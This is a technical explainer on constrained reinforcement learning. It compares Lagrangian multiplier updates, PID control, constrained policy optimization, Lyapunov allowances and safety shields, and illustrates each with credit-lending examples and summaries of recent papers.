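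Paternain and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that constrained MDPs have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded, some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit, and the agent can choose any policy that assigns probabilities to actions. A neural network can represent only some of those policies, so a gap can remain, but it is small if the network can approximate all of them closely.

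The theorem compares two optimal values, so it does not guarantee that training reaches either of them. Knowing the right λ is also not enough to choose a policy, because policies that break the limit can score as well at that λ as the one that meets it.

### A multiplier that never settles

Take a portfolio of identical accounts. Raising the credit limit on a share x of them earns 10x and costs 4x, and the cost limit is 1. The best choice is x = 0.25, which earns 2.5. The Lagrangian is

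$$L(x,\lambda)=10x-\lambda(4x-1)=(10-4\lambda)\,x+\lambda$$

If λ is below 2.5, the best response is to raise every account. If λ is above 2.5, it is to raise none. At exactly 2.5 every x scores the same, including x = 1, which costs four times the limit. Now start at λ = 2.4 with a step size of 0.5, and let the policy adapt fully in each round:

| Round | λ | Share raised | Cost | Cost minus limit | Next λ |
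|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 4 | +3 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2.4 |

Round 5 repeats round 1. Over the four rounds, the average share raised is 0.25, the average cost is 1 and the average return is 2.5. These are exactly the right values, but no single round has the right policy. A smaller step size would keep λ closer to 2.5, but the cost would still jump between 4 and 0. Averaging λ doesn't help either, because its mean over the cycle is 3.15, and the best response to that value is to raise nobody.

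Many training programs save the last policy, so the policy a lender releases depends on where in the cycle training stopped. Three times out of four, the lender would get a policy that raises no limits and earns nothing, and otherwise it would get one that raises every limit and has a cost of 4. A chart of the average cost over recent training rounds would show no problem in either case.

The lender could instead keep all four policies and draw one at random for each account. About 2,500 of 10,000 accounts would get an increase, and the cost would be close to 1, but treating identical customers differently at random may be hard to defend. Drawing one policy for the whole portfolio would be a mistake, because it leaves a one-in-four chance of a cost of 4. If the lender wants a single policy, it has to test each saved version separately, and in this example only the version that grants no increases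 passes.

Real accounts differ in earnings, which makes λ much more stable. Suppose each increase costs the same as before, but earnings per account are spread evenly between 0 and 20 rather than all being 10. The policy then gives increases to the accounts that earn more than 4λ, a share of 1 − λ/5. With the same starting point and step size, the cost falls from 2.08 to 1.65 to 1.39 and continues towards 1 as λ approaches 3.75. λ acts as a cut-off for earnings per unit of cost, so a small change in λ moves only a few accounts across it. The cycle returns if the policy cannot tell profitable accounts from unprofitable ones, because it then treats them all alike.

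Delays in loss data can also bring the swings back. If the lender updated λ monthly using actual losses that took six months to appear, the first five updates would all reflect the original policy. They would raise λ from 2.4 to 5.1, where no account qualifies, before the losses showed any improvement. The lender can avoid this delay by using expected losses, which it can calculate immediately, but λ then depends on the forecasts.

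### PID updates

As long as λ stays above zero, gradient ascent sets it to its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excesses. It therefore stays high for a while after the cost has come down. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, point out that this is what control engineers call a pure integral controller, a type that tends to react late and overshoot. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller instead:

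$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,e_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,D_k\big)$$

$$e_k=J_C(\pi_k)-d,\qquad I_k=\max(0,\,I_{k-1}+e_k),\qquad D_k=\max\big(0,\,J_C(\pi_k)-J_C(\pi_{k-1})\big)$$

The proportional term e_k responds to the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does. The integral term I_k adds up past excesses, as gradient ascent does. The derivative term D_k raises λ when the cost is increasing, even if it is still below the limit. The three gains K set the weight of each term.

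The identical accounts show why the proportional term can help. Suppose the policy no longer jumps to its best response but drifts towards it at a rate a, so that dx/dt = a(10 − 4λ). With only the integral term, dλ/dt = K_I(4x − 1), and together these give

$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2}=-4aK_I\,(4x-1)$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so x swings around 0.25 forever unless x or λ reaches the edge of its range. The proportional term adds −16aK_P·dx/dt to the right-hand side, which acts as friction and brings x to rest at 0.25. But if the policy adapts fully to every λ, as in the table, it still raises either all accounts or none, so no choice of gains will make it raise a quarter of them.

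### What 2,480 training runs found

In the March 2026 version of their paper, Spoor and colleagues compared the two updates on eight simulated robotics tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of tests. In four, a robot moves around a plane and must avoid certain areas or objects. In the other four, a walking robot must move as fast as it can without breaking a speed limit. All runs used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that keeps each policy update small.

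The team first trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ, from 0.1 to 10, to map the best available trade-off between return and cost. They then set two cost limits for each task and tried three methods at each limit: the fixed λ chosen from that map, gradient ascent, and PID. With ten random seeds (repeats that differ only in their random numbers), this came to 2,480 runs.

The table counts how often the cost, averaged over the last 5% of training and over the ten seeds, exceeded the limit.

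| Method | Settings over the limit | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ from the map | 7 of 16 | 506 against a limit of 400 |
| Gradient ascent | 4 of 16 | 27.8 against a limit of 25 |
| PID | 7 of 16 | 27.5 against a limit of 10 |

Gradient ascent's average cost never exceeded a limit by more than about 11%, but individual runs varied much more. On a task with a two-legged "cheetah" and a limit of 400, the average cost was 315 with a standard deviation of 191, so a run one standard deviation above the average would have a cost of 506. Spoor and colleagues warn that a method with a good average can still produce single runs that break the constraint. A lender releases one trained policy, so the spread between runs matters more to it than the average over ten runs.

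Users might also train with a stricter limit than the one they need. A margin of about 10% would have covered most of gradient ascent's average excesses, but not a spread of 60% of the mean.

PID may have done worse here because of how the team configured it. They tested only one setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, which disabled the derivative term. Gradient ascent used a step size of 0.035, so if both updates ran as the formulas are written, the PID multiplier responded to accumulated excesses 350 times more slowly than the gradient ascent multiplier. The team describes its PID setting as the most common one in practice and names the lack of other settings as a limitation.

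The poor results for the fixed λ match the earlier example, where even the exact λ left the policy undetermined. The slope of the trade-off curve is the return the agent gains per extra unit of allowed cost. Where the curve is nearly straight, the slope barely changes, so one λ corresponds to a wide range of costs. On a task in which the robot presses buttons, the curve was roughly straight, and the fixed λ produced a cost of 14 against a limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gap to the smoothing they used to draw the curve.

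The best method for a given task also changed with the limit, so Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits. For a lender, good results at a loss limit of 3% are weak evidence that the same algorithm will work well at 1%.

### Attempts at steadier updates in 2026

Four papers from 2026 propose ways to stop the swings. They use different tasks, limits and measures, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods. All the evidence comes from simulated robots.

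Zhang and colleagues use active disturbance rejection control, which replaces the limit d with a moving target that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d. The method also estimates and corrects for drift in the cost that λ does not cause. The resulting formula has the same form as PID but acts on the distance between the cost and the moving target. Early in training the target is above the limit, so the method allows breaches by design and should be used in a simulator.

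On two navigation tasks with four learning algorithms, the cost exceeded the limit for 29% to 71% of training with the new method, 45% to 73% with PID, and 55% to 81% with gradient ascent. With TD3, the share was 41% for the new method and 70% for PID on one task, but 71% and 73% on the other. On a swimming task, the new method's final policies broke the limit in 14% and 12% of cases, compared with 28% and 38% for PID.

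According to the paper's abstract, the method reduces violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and average cost by up to 67%. Those figures match a single comparison with PID, on one task, at the best of three tested values of one gain. The cost was above the limit for 20% of training at that value and 70% at the worst, compared with 79% for PID. All three values therefore improved on PID, but a user would still have to tune the gain.

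Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute the swings to the multiplier falling once the policy complies, which lets the reward pull the policy back over the limit. They add a second multiplier that never falls. During training, the algorithm tries small random changes to each action and looks for one that lowers the predicted breach. If it finds one, it pulls the policy towards the changed action, and the second multiplier grows. If it finds none, the pull stops, but the multiplier keeps its value. None of this changes the actions the agent takes in the environment.

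Two versions were tested on eight tasks with a cost limit of 25, using 100 test episodes for each of five seeds. The average cost stayed within the limit in all 16 cases, while four gradient-ascent and PID baselines exceeded it in 12 of 32 cases. With a limit of 5, one baseline's average cost on a hopping task was 390, although it had been 7 with a limit of 15.

The new method's average cost was often well below the limit, and one version averaged 0.0 on the cheetah task. This is probably because the method compares the predicted cost of each sampled state and action with the limit, which is stricter than limiting the average. Individual episodes could still exceed the limit. On one navigation task, the cost averaged 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7.

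Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, use an *augmented Lagrangian*, an idea from the 1960s that adds a squared penalty. It replaces the term λ(J_C − d) with

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(J_C-d)\big)^2-\lambda^2}{2\rho}$$

where ρ sets the strength of the squared part. In the example with identical accounts, with ρ = 1 and λ = 2.4, the best response is x = 0.275 instead of x = 1. The cost is 1.1, a step of size ρ moves λ to 2.5, and the next policy is exactly x = 0.25. The squared term gives the score a single peak where the ordinary Lagrangian is flat.

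However, Cheng and colleagues apply the formula to the predicted cost of each action rather than to the overall average. This changes the optimal policy in the example, although they state that it stays the same. At λ = 2.5, the ordinary Lagrangian scores raising and keeping an account equally, while the per-action version with ρ = 1 scores keeping 4 points higher. A lender with a portfolio limit should apply the penalty to the portfolio total.

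Their agent also generates actions with a diffusion model, a kind of network that turns random noise into an action step by step. They report that it met the cost limit on every task they tested. Adding the augmented Lagrangian to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, gave no consistent improvement, so the squared penalty alone cannot explain the agent's results.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned multiplier with a *barrier*, a penalty that starts to grow before the policy reaches the limit. The penalty is −log(−g)/τ, where g is the cost minus the limit, until g reaches −1/τ². It then continues as a straight line with slope τ.

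With identical accounts and τ = 10, the policy settles at x = 0.24 and a cost of 0.96, giving up 0.1 of return to stay slightly below the limit. With τ = 2, it raises every account. Past the limit, the barrier is a fixed penalty of τ per unit of cost, and an increase earns 2.5 per unit, more than the penalty of 2. The lender therefore has to know roughly how profitable a breach could be before choosing τ.

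On four walking tasks with six seeds, the barrier method's average cost was below the limit on every task, for example 432 against a limit of 450. A gradient-ascent baseline exceeded the limit on three tasks and earned less reward on all four. The limits were fairly loose, at half the cost of an unconstrained agent.

### Limiting each policy update

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. In each round it uses data from the current policy π_k to predict what a slightly different policy would cost, and accepts only changes that satisfy

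$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C(s,a)\big]\le d \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\big]\le\delta$$

Here A_C is the extra cost of an action compared with what the old policy would usually do in that state. D_KL measures how far the action probabilities have moved. The second condition keeps the change small because the prediction uses states that the old policy visited, so it becomes less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one.

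If the estimates are accurate and the starting policy complies, each new policy should comply or come close. How close is hard to guarantee. The possible error, which Yang and colleagues also use in their analysis, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\epsilon_C$$

where ε_C is the largest average extra cost in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1,400 times ε_C. The real error is usually far smaller, but a lender could not use this figure to show that it will stay within a loss budget.

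Chow and colleagues describe CPO as safe during training, but in Liu and colleagues' tests its final average cost exceeded the limit of 25 on six of eight tasks, reaching 61 on the hopping task. Liu and colleagues caution that CPO may need more training than their comparison allowed because it does not reuse old data.

### Giving each state its own allowance

Chow and colleagues start from a policy that already meets the limit and use it to give every state s an allowance L(s) for future cost. A new policy must satisfy

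$$c(s)+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[L(s')\big]\le L(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,\qquad\text{with } L(s_0)\le d$$

The current cost plus the expected allowance in the next state s′ must not exceed the current allowance. If this holds in every state, the expected total cost from the start s₀ cannot exceed d. The allowance L is a *Lyapunov function*, which control engineers use to show that a system stays stable.

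Suppose the lender's current credit policy has an expected loss of 30 over twelve months and the limit is 42. The simplest version spreads the spare 12 evenly, so each month the new policy may choose actions whose expected loss, including later losses, is up to 1 higher than under the current policy. After each update, the algorithm recalculates these monthly allowances from the new policy.

The proof shows that if the current policy complies, the next one will too, and will perform at least as well. This holds for every round of training, a guarantee no Lagrangian method can provide. But the proof requires correct transition probabilities and costs, and a lender has only estimates of these. The guarantee that the allowed policies include the best one requires the starting policy to be close to optimal, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check.

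They tested the method on a grid of 625 squares, where a robot had to reach a goal while passing through few obstacles. When the transitions were known, their best version stayed within the limit at every obstacle density, while the Lagrangian method began to exceed it as the density rose. They also trained neural-network versions from random starting policies, which were not guaranteed to be safe. Once training found a safe policy, the later policies remained safe. A lender may be better placed than the robot, because it can start from a credit policy that has stayed within its loss limit for years.

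### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The remaining-budget variable from the previous section addresses the cycling problem in another way. Suppose the lender goes through 10,000 identical accounts one at a time with a total budget of 1. Each increase uses 0.0004, so the budget runs out after 2,500 increases. A policy that raises limits while the budget lasts therefore reaches x = 0.25 without randomizing or finding λ = 2.5. If accounts differ, the agent also has to learn to save some of the budget for better accounts later in the queue.

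The agent also needs an incentive to stop when the budget is used up, such as Jiang and colleagues' infinite penalty on overruns. This penalty limits the total in every run, whereas an ordinary Lagrangian method limits only the average across runs. It requires that at least one policy can stay within the budget whatever happens.

The agent also needs more data because the state is larger. For credit losses, the budget has to count expected losses because actual losses arrive too late. The lender can then keep forecast losses within the budget in every run, but actual losses may still exceed it.

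A trained network can only approximate the optimal policy under an infinite penalty, so it may still propose an increase that exceeds the remaining budget. To prevent this, the lender needs a separate check that compares each proposed action with that budget before the action takes effect.

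## Blocking actions that would breach a limit

A *shield* checks each proposed action before it takes effect and replaces any that could lead to a breach. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea from earlier work on control software to learning agents. Unlike a Lagrangian method, a shield works from the start of training, and it works with almost any learning algorithm. But the lender has to supply a model of how a breach could happen.

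### How a shield decides what to block

A check on today's balance comes too late to stop a breach caused by credit the lender has already approved. Suppose a lender caps drawn card balances at €10 million. Customers owe €8 million and have €4 million of unused credit, including an increase approved this morning. Approving the increase didn't change the balance, which stayed €2 million below the cap. But if customers draw 60% of their unused credit, the balance will reach €10.4 million.

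Alshiekh and colleagues build a shield in four steps. The designer first specifies what is unsafe, using temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. A rule can be as simple as "the balance never exceeds €10 million", or it can involve time, as in "after an increase, the limit stays the same for six months". Software then converts the rule into an automaton, a small state machine that tracks what the rule depends on, such as the months since the last increase.

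The designer then builds a model that lists what could happen after each action, without probabilities. The model can leave out anything that does not affect the rule, such as profit, but it must include every possible outcome that does. In the lender's case, the designer assumes that customers may draw up to 60% of any unused credit and that the lender cannot withdraw credit it has already granted.

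The third step finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever happens. Let Succ(s, a) be the set of states that could follow action a in state s. Start with W₀, all the states that do not break the rule, and repeatedly remove every state that has no safe way forward:

$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } \mathrm{Succ}(s,a)\subseteq W_k\,\}$$

When no more states can be removed, the remaining set W is the *winning region*. The name comes from game theory, because the calculation treats the environment as an opponent that always picks the worst outcome. For the lender, the region contains every state in which the drawn balance plus the most that customers may still draw is at most €10 million. With €8 million drawn, that allows up to €3.33 million of unused credit.

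Finally, the shield allows an action only if every state that could follow it lies in W. It would have blocked the increase that took unused credit past €3.33 million, long before the balance came near the cap.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Their shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the agent can close it again.

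They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in at least one environment that fits the model, the action would leave some chance of a breach whatever the agent did afterwards. How much the shield blocks therefore depends on how cautious the model is. If the lender assumes that customers may draw all their unused credit, it can allow only €2 million of unused credit, and the shield becomes a cap on total exposure.

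### Account rules and portfolio limits

A shield that checks each account separately can enforce a legal ban but not a portfolio limit. Suppose 1,000 accounts each pass an account-level rule for a €500 credit increase, but the portfolio has €200,000 of headroom, enough for only 400 of them. Approving all 1,000 would add €500,000 of credit and breach the limit by €300,000.

Each of the 1,000 checks was correct for its own account, but together they failed because the state they used did not include the headroom. The lender can track the headroom in the state as a remaining budget, so that the 401st request is blocked because nothing is left. If its computers check many accounts at the same time, each check must reserve its €500 before the next one reads the total. Otherwise, all 1,000 could read the same €200,000 and pass.

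The lender also has to decide which 400 customers get the increase. A shield that goes through the accounts in file order will favour whoever comes first. Ranking the accounts by expected profit per euro of credit would be more profitable, and either method satisfies the portfolio limit.

### Limiting the probability of a breach

A worst-case shield can be too strict to use. If a severe enough recession could breach the loss limit under any policy, the winning region is empty. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) therefore also describes shields that accept a small probability of a breach. These shields need the probability of each possible outcome, not just a list of the outcomes.

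The calculation starts with the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state that any policy could achieve. Write β_h(s) for this probability over the next h steps. It is 1 if s is already unsafe. For a safe state, β₀(s) = 0 and

$$\beta_h(s)=\min_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{h-1}(s')$$

The shield allows action a if its own sum, before taking the minimum, is at most a threshold ε.

In a simple example, a portfolio is comfortable, tight or over its cap. In a comfortable month, the lender can hold credit limits, which keeps the portfolio comfortable, or raise them, which makes it tight 10% of the time. From a tight month, the safest action leads back to comfortable 90% of the time and over the cap 10% of the time. The lowest achievable probability of a breach is therefore 0 from a comfortable month and 10% from a tight one. If the lender raises limits in a comfortable month and takes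 the safest actions afterwards, the probability of a breach is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so a shield with ε = 1% allows the increase.

The same shield will allow another increase in the next comfortable month, and in every one after that. Each calculation assumes that the agent will be as careful as possible from then on, but the shield does not make it careful. If the chance of a breach is 1% in each month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one breach in 24 months is

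$$1-0.99^{24}\approx 21\%$$

To keep the 24-month figure at 1%, the lender would have to hold the monthly chance to about 0.04%.

Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and still prefer the step-by-step rule. Banning every risky action can leave the agent with no permitted action. A rule that counts past risks is harder to compute, and it blocks actions because of earlier risks that caused no harm. A lender may disagree if its loss limit covers a whole year.

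Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do limit the total. They add a *safety level* q to each state, which is the highest probability of a future breach that the agent may still accept. Along with each action, the agent chooses a level q(s′) for every state that could come next, subject to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s')$$

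where β is the least achievable probability with no time limit. The average of the new levels cannot exceed the old level, and no state can get a level that is impossible to meet. Chow and colleagues' allowances for each state follow a similar rule, but here the agent decides how to divide the allowance.

Suppose the lender accepts a 5% chance of ever breaching the cap. The first increase requires a level of at least 10% for the tight state. That uses up 0.1 × 10% = 1 percentage point and leaves a level of 4/0.9, or about 4.4%, for the comfortable state. If the portfolio stays comfortable, the level falls to 0.6% after six increases, which allows a seventh only if the agent chooses it at random with a probability below 60%. If the portfolio turns tight and then recovers, its level is zero and it can have no more increases, even though the risk did not lead to a breach.

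Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy the agent learns behind this shield keeps the total probability within the limit, during and after training. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, correct transition probabilities for everything that affects safety, and a starting state from which some policy can meet the limit. If some policy can keep the probability strictly below the limit, the best shielded policy also earns nearly as much as the best compliant policy.

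The calculation must also avoid underestimating risk. The usual way to solve the recursion starts from zero and works upwards, so stopping early makes actions look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also computes an upper bound on the risk.

They tested the shield in six small simulated environments with between 81 and about 100,000 states. In one, which resembles a quota, an agent fills a data buffer and may use the fast setting at most 20 times in 40 steps, with a 0.1% chance of going over. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in all six. CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO also learned to respect the limits, but earned less reward in every environment. The comparison favours the shield because it started with the correct probabilities, while the other methods had to learn from experience.

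### Masks, projection, critics and fallbacks

An action mask is the simplest way to apply a shield. It sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest:

$$\pi_{\text{masked}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,m(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\,m(s,a')}$$

where m is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one. If a policy would keep a limit with 20% probability, raise it by €500 with 50% and raise it by €1,000 with 30%, a ban on the largest increase changes the first two figures to about 29% and 71%. Ready-made versions of PPO and other algorithms accept a mask, so this is easy to set up when the list of actions is short.

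*Projection* replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one:

$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a'\in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\lVert a'-a\rVert$$

Projection replaces an action that would breach a limit with the nearest allowed one, so a proposed increase of €500 becomes €300 if there is €300 of headroom. This works for amounts, but there is no obvious distance between telephoning a customer, sending a letter and offering a payment plan. The nearest action may also be a poor one, because projection takes no account of which customers are profitable or likely to default. For the 1,000 accounts with €200,000 of headroom, projection with the usual squared distance gives every customer €200, while ranking uses the same headroom to give 400 customers €500 each.

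A lender that lacks a model can train a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the chance of a future breach from data. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train one to satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big]$$

where c is 1 in a breach and 0 otherwise. If the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a second policy takes over. This recovery policy learns only to reduce the risk and ignores the reward.

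The team tested the method on six simulated tasks and a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. They report that it balanced successes against violations more efficiently than the next best method, by a factor of 2 to 20 in simulation and 3 on the robot.

The critic needs examples of breaches, which Thananjeyan and colleagues take from earlier data. A lender that has rarely breached its limit has few such examples. The critic also discounts future breaches, so an agent could stay within the threshold by postponing a breach, just as it could with a discounted cost limit.

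*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) combines a learned critic with a budget for expected future cost. If the policy's expected cost is above the budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the action that the critic rates as safest. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that the budget is 40, the policy's expected cost is 46 and the safest action's is 10. The shield then chooses the safest action one time in six, which brings the expected cost down to 40.

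They prove an upper bound on expected cost during training that depends only on the critic's accuracy. A lender would still have to establish how accurate its critic is. The bound also covers only the average cost, not the cost of each run.

Whichever method the lender uses, it needs a *fallback policy* for when no action passes the check. Koenighofer and colleagues suggest a preset action, such as braking or landing a drone, or the least risky action available. A lender might leave all credit limits unchanged, and a payment company might hold the payment for staff to review. But leaving limits unchanged isn't always safe. In the example with €8 million drawn, the balance could still reach €10.4 million. The fallback there would have to freeze unused credit, and the lender must know in advance that it is allowed to do this and can do it in time.

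### When the guarantee fails

A shield's guarantee holds only if its model's assumptions are correct. Suppose the lender had assumed that customers would draw at most half of their unused credit. With €8 million drawn and €4 million unused, the highest balance under that assumption would be exactly €10 million, so the shield would have approved this morning's increase. If customers then draw 60%, the balance reaches €10.4 million and breaches the cap, even though the shield worked as designed.

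How a shield responds to behaviour that the model ruled out depends on how the shield is built. Alshiekh and colleagues count such behaviour as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. In their example, the shield then enters a "paradise state" in which it allows every action. A lender should change this so that an observation the model ruled out triggers an alarm and the fallback policy.

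A model can also be too pessimistic. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, point out that an inaccurate shield may discard safe actions, including the best one. In lending, this error can last because the shield blocks the loans that would reveal it, as in Bouyamourn and Tolbert's trap.

A shield with a correct model can still allow a breach if it cannot observe the state. The lender may not know that a customer has lost a job or borrowed elsewhere, and card purchases may take days to appear in the balance. Koenighofer and colleagues note that computing policies for partly observed problems is hard and sometimes impossible in principle. A shield can instead allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the records. If recent purchases could add €300,000 to the recorded €8 million, the lender should run the check with €8.3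 million.

Some breaches become unavoidable long before they happen. Shperberg and colleagues describe a chain of states in which every action leads one step closer to disaster. The mistake is the action that entered the chain, even though the last action before the disaster seems to be the cause. A lender that blocks whatever it did just before a default could therefore ban reminder letters when the mistake was making the loan.

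Their own method keeps a table of catastrophic combinations of state and action, so that agents sharing it don't repeat one another's mistakes. In a toy environment, it led to fewer catastrophic actions and higher returns than ordinary PPO and several safe learning methods. But it assumes the agent finds out immediately which action was the mistake. It also needs states to recur exactly, but two customers are rarely identical.

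Finally, there may be no safe action left. If the lender's board lowers the cap from €10 million to €7 million while customers owe €8 million, the portfolio is already in breach and no approval rule can change that. In such cases, Koenighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement if possible. The lender could temporarily replace the cap with a rule against new credit until the balance falls below €7 million.

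### What the agent learns behind a shield

A shield can speed up learning because the agent spends less time trying bad actions. Koenighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. They compared an unshielded agent with agents whose shields allowed a collision probability of 0%, 3% or 5% over the next 20 steps. Lower thresholds led to fewer collisions. The agents with 3% and 5% thresholds also learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the 0% agent, which had to fly all the way round the buildings.

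But a shield can hold learning back, because an agent that never sees certain outcomes may generalise badly. Replacing actions after the agent has chosen them also complicates training. If the agent proposes a higher credit limit, the shield keeps the old one, and the account earns €5 that month, the training algorithm has to attribute the €5 to either the proposed increase or the decision to keep the old limit.

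Koenighofer and colleagues recommend crediting the action that was carried out, so that the agent doesn't learn a false link between increases and the €5. Thananjeyan and colleagues credit the proposed action, arguing that the agent would otherwise learn nothing about its proposal and might keep making it. Their agent learns what happens after it proposes an action, including the effect of the shield.

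When a shield replaces an agent's forbidden actions with safe ones, the agent can come to depend on the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues explain that if a forbidden proposal earns the reward of the safe action that replaces it, an optimal policy can include that proposal. If the training algorithm penalises such proposals instead, they may still appear in the final policy, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

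Without it, an agent managing the 1,000 accounts might learn to propose an increase for every account, starting with the most profitable, and rely on the shield to stop after 400. In training, this scores the same as choosing the 400 accounts itself. If a software update bypasses the shield, the same policy breaches the limit by €300,000 on the first day. An agent trained with a mask is no safer, because it has never tried the forbidden actions and its preferences among them may be arbitrary.

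A lender should therefore design the system to stop making changes whenever the shield is unavailable. It should also run the agent without the shield in a simulator to find out how much of the safety comes from the agent and how much from the shield. If the lender later changes the shield's rules, it may need to retrain the agent. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the usual convergence results carry over to shielded learning only if the shield stays the same.

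### Option shielding compared with multipliers and penalties

Some actions are safe for one step but begin an unsafe sequence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking whole sequences of actions, called *options*. An option is a fixed behaviour, such as driving to the next intersection, that runs until a stopping condition is met. A lender's equivalent might be a six-month payment plan.

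Their method starts from a set of rules that gives the probability that a single action is safe. A critic then learns the probability that every step of an option o will be safe:

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where T is the number of steps before the option ends. The critic learns this from experience, so the designer does not need a full model of the environment. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the option's estimated safety and rescales the results to add up to 1.

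This reweighting makes the agent less likely to choose a risky option but does not block it. Suppose the policy would choose a risky option with an estimated 50% probability of being safe 80% of the time, and an option with a 100% probability 20% of the time. After reweighting, the agent still chooses the risky option two-thirds of the time. Reweighting removes an option only if its estimated probability of being safe is zero.

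Ascari and colleagues tested the method in a simulated city where an agent had to reach a goal without driving into pedestrians. The larger of the two maps also had a forbidden military zone. On the smaller map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so it could not always stop in time. Each method trained for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds. The table gives the reduction in total violations compared with each baseline, both for critics trained during the run and for critics trained beforehand.

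| Map | Baseline | Critic trained during the run | Critic trained beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Options without a safety method | 87% | Almost no violations |
| Large | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 83% | Almost no violations |
| Small | Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 80% | 99% |
| Small | Options with a fixed penalty | 79% | 99% |
| Small | Shield that checks one step at a time | 75% | 98% |

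The shielded agents learned to reach the goal on both maps. On the large map, the fixed-penalty agent never reached it with any of the six penalties the team tried. The Lagrangian agent could reach it, but its results depended heavily on tuning. In trial runs, the chosen setting averaged 773 violations, while another had only 206 but never reached the goal.

The team tried 16 Lagrangian settings on each map and chose the one with the fewest violations among those that solved the task, so the baseline was tuned with some care. However, the shield had much more information. It started with correct safety rules and error-free sensors for the neighbouring squares, while the Lagrangian agent learned about a danger only by being penalised for a violation. The results suggest that reliable safety rules are valuable when a designer has them. They don't show how a shield would perform with the incomplete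 information a lender has about its customers.

The critics trained beforehand also needed a separate phase of data collection, in which an agent may have to try dangerous options to learn that they are dangerous. The results for the critic trained during the run therefore better indicate what to expect when an agent learns live.

### Separate risk layers in trading

Koenighofer and colleagues list computer games, robotics and autonomous driving as applications of shielding, but nothing in finance. Financial companies use simpler checks of the same kind, including a rules engine for debt collection in New York and capacity rules for payment gateways, which later sections describe.

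Trading systems can also separate risk control from the search for profit. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* (Chistiakov and Yanovich, 2026) documents a four-stage design called AMATS. Forecasting models predict returns, a language model turns the forecasts into a proposed strategy, a risk layer sets the size of the position, and a final component places the orders. The risk layer can also hedge the position, halt trading or mask actions that would break limits on exposure, leverage or correlation. Neither the language model nor the order-placing component can override it.

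The risk layer is itself a reinforcement learning agent. Its reward includes a penalty for *drawdown*, the fall in the portfolio's value from its previous peak. The hard limits are separate constraints, so the agent cannot breach them for extra profit.

Chistiakov and Yanovich ran three controlled studies on parts of the design, comparing ways of distributing training updates, representing prediction targets and giving feedback to the risk component. None compared trading with and without the hard limits, so the studies do not estimate how many breaches the layer would prevent.

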